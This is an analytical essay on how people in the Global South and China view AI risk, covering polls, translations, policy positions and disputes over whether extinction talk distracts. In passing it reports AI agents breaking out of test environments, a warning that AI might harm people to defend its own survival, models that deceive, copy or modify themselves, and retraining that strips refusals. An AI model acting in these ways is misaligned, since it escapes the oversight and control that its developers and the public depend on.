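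The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Someone who reserves "existential" for the end of humanity can still accept that AI might do lasting, catastrophic damage to whole societies. The more useful reply is that vulnerability also matters in the scenarios Singh and Vale want to set aside. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in a country with few hospitals, and a cyberattack on the power grid would do more harm where repairs would be slow. Their reasoning therefore gives poor countries good reason to worry about extreme risks as well as present ones.

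### Attention and power

Singh and Vale also think that imagined apocalypses distract from real hazards. They say some risks attract interest because they are sudden, easy to picture and flattering to human ingenuity. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, the Ghanaian philosopher Caesar Atuire and other bioethicists and philosophers, develops this point. They argue that catastrophe "sells too well". Algorithmic bias or a loss of privacy looks trivial next to the death of everyone, they say, and donors who accept the comparison pay for more research on catastrophe. They blame effective altruism, which asks people to do as much good as they can, and the related philosophy of longtermism, which gives great weight to the enormous number of people who may live in the future.

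These scholars do not deny that future people count, but they object that followers of both philosophies tend to leave existing institutions unexamined and even to admire the billionaires who benefit from them. They would start with the power of the large AI companies, whose pursuit of profit can lead them to overlook discrimination and exploited labour, and would ask the people harmed to help design the remedies.

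Jecker and colleagues argue that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns, but they do not measure whether it does. Their argument fits African policy poorly, since the African Union's AI strategy barely mentions existential risk. If anything, extinction is the concern that has been crowded out there. The worry makes more sense for a ministry with three people working on AI, where sending one to a meeting about superintelligence takes a third of them away from other work, and for foundations choosing what to fund.

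Their point about power is also consistent with taking extreme risk seriously. A company that can ignore workers in Nairobi can probably also ignore warnings about its next model. The compulsory audits and incident reports that scientists in the IDAIS dialogues requested would restrict the same companies.

### Why stronger AI could hurt poor countries most

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) also begin with vulnerability in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. Abungu and colleagues define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They thought such systems might exist in five to ten years.

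They expect such systems to encounter conditions common in developing countries, such as weak institutions, frequent wars, and economies that depend on cheap labour. They describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier conflict, lasting dictatorship, manipulation on a new scale, further cultural subordination, and AI that its makers cannot align with human values, which could kill many people or even cause human extinction.

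Rich countries send work such as telemarketing and IT support to poorer ones because wages there are lower. Abungu and colleagues argue that once a machine does the work for less, companies will bring it home, and that better robots could then do the same to factory jobs. Countries that export labour would earn less for what they sell, while the profits from AI would go mainly to the countries that own it. Abungu and colleagues also discuss war. Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020, so a technology that makes fighting deadlier would worsen more conflicts there.

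AI could cause the first five dangers while doing exactly what its owners wanted. A minister who regards a machine takeover as science fiction therefore still has reasons to care about the most advanced systems.

This is also the best reply to Singh and Vale. Abungu and colleagues accept that today's AI may already cause some version of these harms, but they expect much worse from future AI and conclude that "being concerned about AI in a general way will not suffice". A government that prepares only for biased software could be unprepared for AI that makes its main export worthless.

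The sixth danger, extinction, is harder to present as a particular concern for poor countries because it would affect everybody. A government with a debt crisis could reasonably leave prevention to the United States and China, which build the systems. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that existing problems already take up most of these countries' resources. To persuade such a government, they need to show that a poor country's efforts would make a difference.

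### Five means of influence

Abungu had taken up that question a year earlier with Malonza and Adan. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), they argue that developing countries could matter a good deal to whether AI causes a global catastrophe. They identify five ways these countries could affect the outcome, each of which depends on how the technology develops.

1. **Supercomputers.** A country may build machines powerful enough to train highly capable AI, and can then regulate their use.
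2. **Data centres.** Developers rent computing power through the cloud, and some of the buildings that supply it may be in developing countries.
3. **Human feedback.** Workers compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Much of this work takes place in developing countries.
4. **Open models.** Local companies and researchers can retrain a public model, and might make it more dangerous.
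5. **International rules.** Developing countries have often influenced how treaties are written and used.

The first two are weak for most of Africa. The continent has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, published by the American think tank CSIS. Almost 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2025, according to Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026). India and Brazil have better prospects, but even there a government that imposed strict conditions might lose the data centre to a neighbouring country, and most governments badly want the investment. Data centres would be more useful under an international agreement. They are large and fixed and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find them, but only if the host country let them in.

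Supplying human feedback gives countries less leverage over AI than it seems to. Millions of people in places such as Kenya, India and the Philippines label data for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to E-International Relations. But companies can move the work elsewhere, and they increasingly use AI systems to judge other AI systems. Developers also use human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so withdrawing it might make a model behave worse rather than delay it. Governments should protect these workers for their own sake, but they would gain little control over AI by doing so.

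In 2023 Abungu and colleagues had to ask whether developers would keep publishing powerful models. Three years later anybody can download GLM-5.2, so the condition for the fourth means has clearly been met. A government has real authority over laboratories and companies on its territory, and could require them to test a model after retraining it, but it has almost none over a person working at home with a rented server. Regulating open models is therefore more a duty than a way to influence global risk, since it reduces only the danger coming from one country. It also protects better against misuse than against a machine takeover, because retraining can remove a model's refusals with little computing power, while creating a far more capable system still takes an enormous amount.

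International rules are the most promising of the five. Developing countries outnumber developed ones, and their arguments have changed treaties before. Abungu and colleagues cite climate talks, where developing countries argued that cutting carbon would hold back their growth, and patents, where they argued that public health mattered more than protecting intellectual property. In September 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*. That would give countries without their own testers a source of independent evaluations.

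The two examples offer only limited encouragement, because in both, developing countries wanted looser obligations for themselves. Preventing an AI catastrophe would mean imposing tighter obligations on the United States and China, which is much harder. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has joined it. Uniting developing countries is also difficult. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University report, finds that these countries have limited power to set the agenda and depend on a few countries and large firms for AI.

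Together, developing countries could help to block a safety treaty as well as to write one. Abungu and colleagues recognise that this influence could work either way when they ask what would happen if developing countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their growth.

### Is pessimism a luxury?

In *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025), a professor at Utrecht University, argues that the West suffers from "pessimism paralysis" about digital technology. Most of the world's young people live in the Global South, and many have recently come online through cheap phones and data. For them the internet offers a little more freedom, even with the surveillance. Arora accepts that fears about technology are legitimate, but thinks they have to take account of how all its users feel. In the essay, written for Translated's research centre, she treats despair as a privilege and contrasts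 these young users with American billionaires who build luxury bunkers. She also criticises the technologists now touring conferences to apologise for their inventions.

An opinion column in the South China Morning Post applied the same idea to AI policy. The only source cited here for the column is an AI-generated summary, Smith's *AI Pessimism is a Luxury the Global South Cannot Afford*, so the details are uncertain. The column reportedly argues that countries with urgent needs in farming, health and education cannot wait for perfect rules while the West debates superintelligence. Chowdhury's *AI can be a great leveller for the Global South*, another column in the same newspaper, gives Bangladesh as an example of what cheap, modest uses of AI can achieve.

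The economic reasoning is clearest in *La IA protrabajador*, an article in *Perfil* by the Argentine economist Ramiro Albrieu. He argues that people in poorer economies specialise less. A plumber also writes the quotes, collects the payments and looks for customers, and generative AI is good at those side tasks. Albrieu cites an experiment in which less educated workers gained the most from using it. Latecomers can also adopt a mature version of a technology and avoid the early mistakes. He calls pessimism a luxury the South can't allow itself, but he criticises optimists almost as strongly for forgetting that the benefits of technology are not shared without institutions and public investment.

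Albrieu and Dong disagree about which effect will be larger. Albrieu is thinking of a plumber who keeps his customers and serves them better, while Dong is thinking of a factory that never opens. Both could happen in the same country. Dong's pessimism comes from asking what poor countries in particular stand to lose, and it leads to practical proposals. Dong wants developing countries to demand a G20 working group on AI's effect on tax revenue, and wants the next AI summit to discuss the systemic risk to redistribution.

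Faizan (2026), writing from Islamabad, agrees that the South cannot risk a backlash against AI, which he thinks comes from countries saturated with it. But he points out that only 5% of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, which makes people there easier to deceive. CSIS's *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?* uses an International Monetary Fund index and finds that developing economies are more hopeful about AI than rich ones but less ready for it.

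The hope is well documented. FlowingData (2026) reports Stanford figures in which 84% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said that AI products excited them, against 38% in the United States. Stuff describes another survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, in which nearly 80% expected AI to improve education. Neither result measures views on catastrophic risk, and a person can be excited by a translation app and still fear an engineered virus. The Stanford researchers also link enthusiasm to trust in the government to regulate, so some of the optimists may be hopeful because they expect rules.

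The argument that worrying about catastrophe is a luxury conflates limits on using AI with limits on building it. It is strong against rules that would keep a farmer from using a crop-disease tool, but much weaker against limits on training the next frontier model, since the farmer would keep the present one. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* usefully separates the two, advising governments with heavy debts to stay out of the race to build AI and to help businesses adopt it instead.

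A slowdown now would mean worse tools for the poor in five years, because today's cheap models depend on earlier spending to push the frontier. How much this drawback of any pause matters depends on whether poor countries are short of better models or of electricity, data and training. Judging by the African Union's own list, it is mostly the latter for now.

### Which countries the term covers

These scholars use "Global South" in different ways. Singh and Vale treat it as a metaphor for the suffering that capitalism and colonialism cause, which need not be tied to geography. Abungu names India and Singapore as his leading examples of developing countries with influence in his 2023 paper, but explicitly leaves out Singapore, along with China, in his 2024 paper. Cai and Guan object to treating the group as a single actor because they find large gaps in capability within it, which they think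 make it unlikely to act together.

The Global South's shifting membership weakens the case for its influence. The countries that would suffer most from advanced AI have weak states, recurring wars and a single export. The countries that might change AI's course are India, Singapore and Brazil, which have engineers, data centres and influential diplomats. A reader who combines the two papers could wrongly conclude that the most vulnerable countries are also the most influential. Niger, for example, where most people live without reliable electricity, has good reason to care about highly capable AI but would need India to act.

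## How common each view is in China, and how far public statements can be trusted

The warnings and doubts that reach English readers come from a few dozen Chinese scientists, officials and company founders, in a country of 1.4 billion people. Polls give some idea of what everyone else thinks. Pollsters who find high hopes for AI in the Global South usually find them in China too, but few pollsters have asked about catastrophe.

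### What the polls measure

The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG. The news report *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) covers a November 2025 poll on trust in AI by the public relations firm Edelman. The polling company Ipsos (2026) included China in the latest edition of its AI Monitor. Two other surveys asked about work. South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) reports one by University College London, and a market research firm published the other in S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026).

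| Poll | What people agreed with | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2025, in The New York Times | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | United States 35% |
| Edelman, November 2025 | They trust AI | 87% | Brazil 67%, United States 32% |
| University College London, May 2026, in South China Morning Post | They worry that AI will mean fewer jobs | Under 10% | |
| S&P Global, June 2026 | AI might replace their job | About half | United States about half, India two-thirds |
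| Ipsos, 2026 | AI excites them | 83% | India 79%, Australia 36% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | They use AI tools that they do not always trust | 79% | Australia 52% |

Several organisations asking different questions have all found that people in China like AI more than people in rich Western countries do, so that general result is hard to doubt. The details are less certain. Most Chinese respondents told Edelman that they trust AI, but most told Ipsos that they do not always trust the AI tools they use. The same person could give both answers, trusting AI as a national project but still checking what a chatbot says.

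The two results on jobs are further apart, although the surveys came out within weeks of each other. S&P Global polled only adults who use the internet. It is also easier to agree that AI "might" replace your job than to say you are worried about it. A question about extinction would have the same problem, since someone can think a disaster is possible without worrying about it.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI with about 900 respondents in China, does mention extinction. One of its four statements about risk was that unchecked AI development "could pose existential threats to humanity". The other three concerned losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions, unemployment, and the manipulation of voters. The survey also included the claim that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats. A person can accept both claims about existential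 threats, and even somebody who expects the government to keep AI in check can easily accept the warning, because it is about "unchecked" development.

According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, optimism and fear can look identical in Chinese polls. An office worker who adopts every new tool for fear of losing her job to a colleague who uses it would count as an enthusiast in most of these figures. Outsiders also cannot always check the numbers. A footnote in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that Ipsos provided the 2025 figures for China and may not have included them in its published reports.

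### Students and AI researchers

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports an April 2024 survey that asked students in Beijing directly about AI and human extinction. Two researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited the students over three days on online forums open only to members of each university, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan.

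Eighty percent of the students surveyed thought AI would do more good than harm. Asked whether AI could threaten the existence of the human race, 17.3% agreed and 63.7% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

American adults had also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so that ranking alone is weak evidence of a difference between the countries. They differ more clearly on the question about extinction itself. In a YouGov poll with similar wording, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates in the United States when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years, so the wording probably explains some of the gap.

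Existential risk was the students' second most common top concern about AI, after surveillance. In their daily lives, 31% reported worrying about AI and 49% reported worrying little or not at all, compared with 72% of Americans.

Of the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. In American polls, between 51% and 61% supported one. Among the students, 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. The 85.3% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers found no Chinese survey showing how often people there want the government to regulate other things.

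This is close to the official position, which favours regulation and international cooperation but not a halt. Students may have thought it safest to agree with the state, particularly since they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. A reader of *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* asked whether this had affected the answers, and one of the researchers replied that the students had seemed relaxed and mostly amused. Better evidence of candour is that they ranked surveillance as their top worry, even though the Chinese government relies heavily on it.

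The respondents were student volunteers at two universities. About 60% were men, who were somewhat more optimistic than the women. The survey was also done before the rise of DeepSeek and before AI agents began breaking out of test environments, so the students' views may have changed since.

There is less evidence about the views of Chinese AI researchers, who have more influence on what companies build. The student survey cites an earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, in which 76% of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI" was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. That question did not cover whether strong AI would be dangerous.

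For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the companies that Field and colleagues counted as frontier developers were all American-owned, and their evidence on China comes mainly from one professor. The professor reported that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. The remark about Chinese companies may also be out of date, because the interviews took place almost a year before the plans of DeepSeek's and Zhipu's founders for self-improving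 models became public.

In these interviews, people at the big laboratories took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. One participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". In China, the best-known warnings have come from professors, while the companies were mostly quiet until 2026. Seniority may explain some of the difference, since six of the nine academics in the study were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who have more reason to worry about their job prospects than an established professor like Andrew Yao.

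Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries. They searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", then for terms they came across in the process, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found a paper by computer scientists at Peking University, who thought an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. They also found a 2020 warning by Fang Bingxing, who heads a network security laboratory in Guangzhou, that AI systems might one day harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

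These statements show that such fears are not confined to the West. They don't show how common the fears are, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and, as they explain, did not try to be systematic. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an "influential minority", which is probably still accurate but is based on judgement rather than a count.

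### Why alarm is rarer in China

The New York Times gives several reasons for Chinese optimism about AI. People encounter useful AI every day, such as driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities and medical chatbots that save patients a wait at the hospital, and most leading Chinese models are free. The government promotes AI heavily and plans for it to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027. Many people have also seen new technology improve their lives very quickly. The writer Afra Wang describes her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her apartment. Some parents let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit anything harmful.

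These explanations account well for why people like AI products, but less well for why people do not fear a superintelligence, because a helpful medical chatbot gives no evidence about whether a far more powerful system would be safe.

Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), another report from the same newspaper, republished in Singapore by The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. In a Russian summary of the report, Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, one interviewee asks how anyone could persuade the Party to fear something that lives in a computer when the Party can cut off a whole city's electricity. The authorities might notice a rogue AI too late for these measures to work, which is also a weakness of the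 kill switches in the official safety framework.

Liang Fang, who works on AI safety at Concordia AI, attributed the difference to culture. According to Minval Politika, she said that Chinese thought stresses the "unity of heaven and humanity", so people see technology as a companion rather than a creature that turns on its maker, as in *Frankenstein*. Others point to China's distance from the frontier of AI development. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes engineers at leading Chinese laboratories who still trail the Americans by months or more and feel that the apocalypse is a first-world problem. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect runaway self-improvement soon, and that officials seem to agree.

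If culture were the main reason, attitudes should change slowly whatever the models can do, but if distance from the frontier were, worry should grow as Chinese models catch up. The second prediction has fit events better in 2026, when Zhipu began releasing a model in stages and its founder, Tang Jie, spoke of new risks to human oversight. Culture also can't explain why Zeng Yi and his critics disagree, since they grew up with the same traditions.

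But China's lag behind American models may be too short to justify much calm. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published before the May 2026 summit, cites two estimates that put Chinese models seven or eight months behind. With that gap, a Chinese laboratory would encounter a danger less than a year after the Americans did.

### What Chinese editors cut

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on more than 60 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays, collected in the first half of 2026 by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The essays were *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's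 Dario Amodei. All four predict superintelligence within a few years and treat rivalry between the United States and China as central.

Only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned the rivalry between the US and China. The share was 60% among pieces on *AI 2027* and 18% among pieces on Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Era, a popular account on the messaging app WeChat, summarised *AI 2027* with a timeline that left out everything about China.

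AI Frontiers argues that individual writers and editors most likely made these choices without an order from the state, because the originals are freely available in China and some outlets did discuss the sensitive passages. Readers' tastes may also matter, since people who follow AI accounts are more interested in the technology than in deterrence. Taste is hard to separate from self-censorship, because an editor who cuts a paragraph to avoid trouble can say that it would not have interested readers.

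AI Era's summary of Amodei's essay kept the warnings that AI could escape human control, so censorship does not seem to be the main reason that Chinese people talk less about extinction. But censorship does distort what they learn about the people who warn of it. The summary called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay treats the Chinese government as a danger. Its readers would have been poorly prepared when he proposed a slowdown in September and also wanted to keep American chip controls.

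The coverage is weaker evidence of agreement. Of the 61 main pieces, 85% took no position on the essay they described, which AI Frontiers interprets as serious and sympathetic engagement. A neutral summary shows that an editor expected readers to be interested, but not that anybody was convinced. The two most popular essays probably had over a million readers each in total, which is a lot for a long policy essay but a tiny fraction of the Chinese public.

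### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

Pessimism about AI's everyday harms can still draw censorship or criticism in China. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. China also has no independent labour unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Posts about crashes may be more sensitive than warnings of human extinction because they can implicate a particular manufacturer, city and regulator. People in China may therefore be more pessimistic about ordinary harms than public statements suggest.

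Despite these limits, the Jamestown Foundation reports that prominent Chinese sceptics publicly question AI's economic promise, its effect on workers and its safety, while a group of advisers wants to accelerate its development.

Sounding worried also brings rewards. A scientist who signs an international statement may get invitations, co-authors and a reputation abroad, and a company that signs a safety pledge looks more respectable to foreign customers. Since President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, repeating the phrase has been a way to show loyalty at home. A speech about human control from late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of what the speaker believes than Zhang Bo's complaint in 2022 that people had already lost control.

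The most convincing statements go against the speaker's interest. In September 2026 the foreign ministry described American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, so a Chinese scientist who now argues for a slowdown has something to lose. Someone who gives the same warning to engineers in Chinese as at a meeting abroad in English is probably not saying it to please foreigners.

### Who chooses the translations

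Most English-speaking readers can't make that comparison themselves. They depend on a few newsletters, think tanks and campaign groups that decide which Chinese texts to translate. MIRI, one of the campaign groups, opens its July 2026 memo with the claim that China has been willing to work on global AI governance since at least 2017. The quotations that follow include one from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned of "reckless competition" at the World Economic Forum in 2025. They may all be accurate, but MIRI chose them to support its claim.

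Concordia AI's reliability is harder to judge. Much of what English readers know about the subject comes from its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia AI also helps Chinese laboratories write safety frameworks, so it has some interest in showing that safety is gaining ground. But it has often published evidence to the contrary, such as discouraging results from its own tests and CAICT's low ranking of loss of control.

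Selection can also make China look more reckless than it is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies that sell AI to the military warned officials about Chinese ambitions. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won lucrative government contracts, as did Palantir, which also gave such warnings.

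These beliefs about China affect American decisions. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often hears people in the industry say that the United States cannot slow down because China won't, while admitting that they are not experts on China. For years, several AI experts also insisted that the Chinese were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI was coming. Thompson instead asked a dozen specialists, which is better, although the answers still depend on which specialists he chose.

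A better method is to choose the material before knowing what it contains. The study of the four essays comes closest, because its author picked the essays and then counted how Chinese outlets treated them, including outlets that cut or ignored the awkward parts. Nobody appears to have done the same for speeches by Chinese officials or academicians. That would mean collecting every talk from, for example, three years of the World AI Conference and counting how many mention loss of control.

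### Acts that would show belief

Another approach is to look at what people are willing to give up, since someone who did not believe in the danger would have little reason to sacrifice money, time or power. Some sacrifices would be particularly good evidence that Chinese companies or officials take catastrophic risk seriously.

| Act | What it would cost | How far anyone in China had gone by early December 2026 |
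|---|---|---|
| Hold back a finished model because of a dangerous ability | Sales and users | Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages |
| Publish bad results from tests for loss of control | Reputation | DeepSeek has reportedly run such tests but not published them |
| Spend scarce money and chips on controlling AI | Slower progress | Tang Jie promised heavy spending on research into how models work inside |
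| Give a regulator the power to stop a model over extreme risks | Growth, and companies' goodwill | Officials are drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents |
| Let foreign experts inspect a frontier model | Secrets | No known case |

Most of these acts are partial or only promised, and an act is evidence of concern about catastrophic risk only if that concern motivated it. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed releasing their chatbots for months, which was costly, but they were waiting for rules that mostly concerned what chatbots could say.

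China's response to Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld for fear of hackers, shows that officials can act on a belief that AI is dangerous without restraint. According to Mint, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the model, and Zhipu announced in August 2026 that it had done so. Officials evidently believed that AI could be dangerous in a cyberattack and concluded that China needed the same ability. That makes sense when the danger is a rival's weapon, but it would be a bad response to an AI that nobody can control.

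Speakers who make no sacrifices to reduce the risk may still be sincere. A regulator may think that loss of control would be terrible but is decades away, and so see little reason to make sacrifices for protection now. A company may believe the danger is near but expect its competitors to carry on regardless. Sacrifice works best as a test of sincerity for people who claim that the danger is both serious and close, and who could do something about it alone.

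Americans do not always pass this test either. In the unofficial talks that Geopolitechs describes, some Chinese experts argued that if the United States truly feared frontier AI, it would strengthen its own regulation before racing ahead. The American side replied that California had a law on frontier AI and that existing federal rules already applied. Since then Amodei has postponed a training run by at least six weeks, a larger sacrifice than any leading Chinese developer is known to have made for the same reason, though still a small one given how he has described the danger.

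### Is the safety talk only diplomacy?

Sceptics think Chinese officials talk about AI safety mainly because it gives China a part in writing international rules and a platform for complaining about American export controls. In his July speech, Xi followed his remark on human control by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Mint took this as a jab at the ban on selling advanced chips to China.

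Alex Colville of the China Media Project has the same doubt about the companies. Seventeen of them signed a safety pledge in December 2024, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on preventing catastrophe. But ten of the 17 had also contributed to official standards that put political content first, and Colville concludes that they probably understood "safety" in the pledge the same way. A set of sample test questions, sold as a supplement to the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

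Colville shows that the companies know the word's political meaning, but does not show that this is the only meaning they have in mind. They already had to pass content tests to launch a chatbot legally, so a pledge that covered only those tests would have added nothing.

Statements by security officials give the sceptics better support. Thorbecke reports in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, did not mention human extinction in his September 2026 article on the dangers of AI. Two months later the Party journal Qiushi printed a warning about human survival, but this was a few days before a summit with the American president, when a sceptic would expect one.

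The main reply is that the change in China began earlier and went deeper than diplomacy required. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift over the previous two years in how people in Chinese AI viewed and discussed safety. Some of the evidence comes from domestic documents. The 2024 requirements for generative AI services, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, call for providers to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Companies use this technical text to prepare for a government filing, so it is unlikely to have been meant as a message to foreigners. It also lists incitement against the socialist system among the main risks, so its drafters evidently worried about both political content and dangerous model capabilities.

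Diplomacy toward the United States also fails to explain why the foreign ministry and two state newspapers attacked Amodei's proposal in September 2026. If Chinese officials had been talking about safety to please the Americans, the proposal was a good opportunity to agree with him, at least in public. They may have had a different diplomatic aim, such as winning over developing countries that resent American control of the technology. But a theory that can explain both welcoming and rejecting a proposal is hard to test, and governments regularly make diplomatic use of warnings they believe.

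The mandatory standard for AI agents could give better evidence than public statements do. If the final text makes companies test for deception or self-copying and lets a regulator block models that fail, Chinese developers will face product delays at home, which would be hard to explain as a show for foreign diplomats. If it requires only logs and a stop button, it will still make agents safer, but it won't give sceptics a reason to change their minds.

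## Whether the US and British camps fit debates elsewhere

People in China and the Global South can hold sincere views about AI that don't fit any of the camps English-speaking readers know. Six questions distinguish existential-risk proponents, accelerationists, critical scholars and those who see AI as normal technology. The table applies the same questions to seven positions from elsewhere. A dash means the answer is unclear from the statements cited here.

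| Position | Can AI escape control? | How likely is catastrophe, and how soon? | Should development slow? | Who should govern? | Are weights better open? | Does talk of extinction distract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes, and it may deceive its testers | Serious, with large cyberattacks possible soon | Only for dangerous models | States together | Only without dangerous biological knowledge | No |
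| Gao Wen | Some systems might | One concern among many | Only for systems that exceed their design or change their goals | Regulators, in cooperation with the United States | – | – |
| Chinese state | Yes | Severe, but probably not soon | No | State regulators, and the UN abroad | Yes, so far | No, but American warnings serve American interests |
| Chinese AI companies | Zhipu's founder sees a risk; most say little | Rarely discussed | No, though some now release models in stages | The state, plus voluntary pledges | Mostly yes | – |
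| Governments that put access first | Rarely discussed | Rarely discussed | – | The UN, with a larger say for poor countries | Access matters most | Capacity comes first |
| Singh and Vale's essay for AI Now | Not the main danger | Poor communities already face grave harm | – | – | – | Yes |
| Abungu and colleagues | Yes, as one of six dangers | Very capable AI perhaps by 2029 to 2034 | – | States, with poor countries shaping treaties | Risky, since anyone can retrain them | No |

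Yao comes closest to fitting one of the US and British camps, the existential-risk proponents. He shares their fear of losing control of AI and their preference for agreements between states, but he has asked for tests and limits, while MIRI wants a halt. Singh and Vale agree with the critical scholars on every question they answer, which is unsurprising because an American research group published their essay.

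Abungu and colleagues combine the views of two camps. They count human extinction among the dangers of AI, as MIRI would, but most of their argument is about wages, wars and who owns the profits. American critics of the AI industry often treat talk of extinction as a distraction from those subjects, but Abungu and colleagues see no conflict between the two. Gao is close to the normal-technology camp except on systems that rewrite their own goals, the kind MIRI fears.

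Some of the dashes are there because the question does not suit the person answering it. "Should development slow?" makes most sense to someone who could slow it. A minister in Kigali with no frontier laboratory to regulate can only say what the United States or China should do, and it is reasonable for her to talk about electricity instead.

### The Chinese state, question by question

The Chinese state is a better test because it has answered nearly every question, and no American or British camp gives the same set of answers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework has accepted since 2024 that AI might compete with people for control, a risk most accelerationists would call a pretext for regulation. But officials refuse to slow down, which separates them from MIRI. They also trust the state to regulate, unlike Andreessen, who wants regulators to step aside. And they have let companies publish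 the weights of very strong models, which most existential-risk proponents oppose.

Of the US and British camps, the view of AI as normal technology is closest to that of Chinese policymakers. CNA describes them as generally treating AI as powerful but governable, a risk that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed the normal-technology view, would accept most of that, but for different reasons. They expect AI to spread slowly, while the Chinese government is trying to speed that up. They also worry about concentrated power, and the Party wants more central control over AI. They do not expect AI to escape control suddenly, a scenario described in the 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

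People's reasons for their positions suggest what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor should reconsider if AI spreads through the economy much faster than electricity did. That would hardly alarm officials in Beijing, who are trying to make it happen. Kendra Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open weights. Based on its response to COVID-19, she expects Beijing would then close itself off rather than tell other countries what had happened.

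The poor fit between these camps and China's position may have more to do with how governments work than with China. Before his September 2026 talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, remarks on the apparent paradox that an American president had sided with Beijing against restraint while both governments agreed to talk about the risks. Trump had dismissed efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy", so he reached Beijing's policy from nearly the opposite premise. Any government has to weigh growth, security and public order against each other, so its position will look inconsistent when compared with a manifesto.

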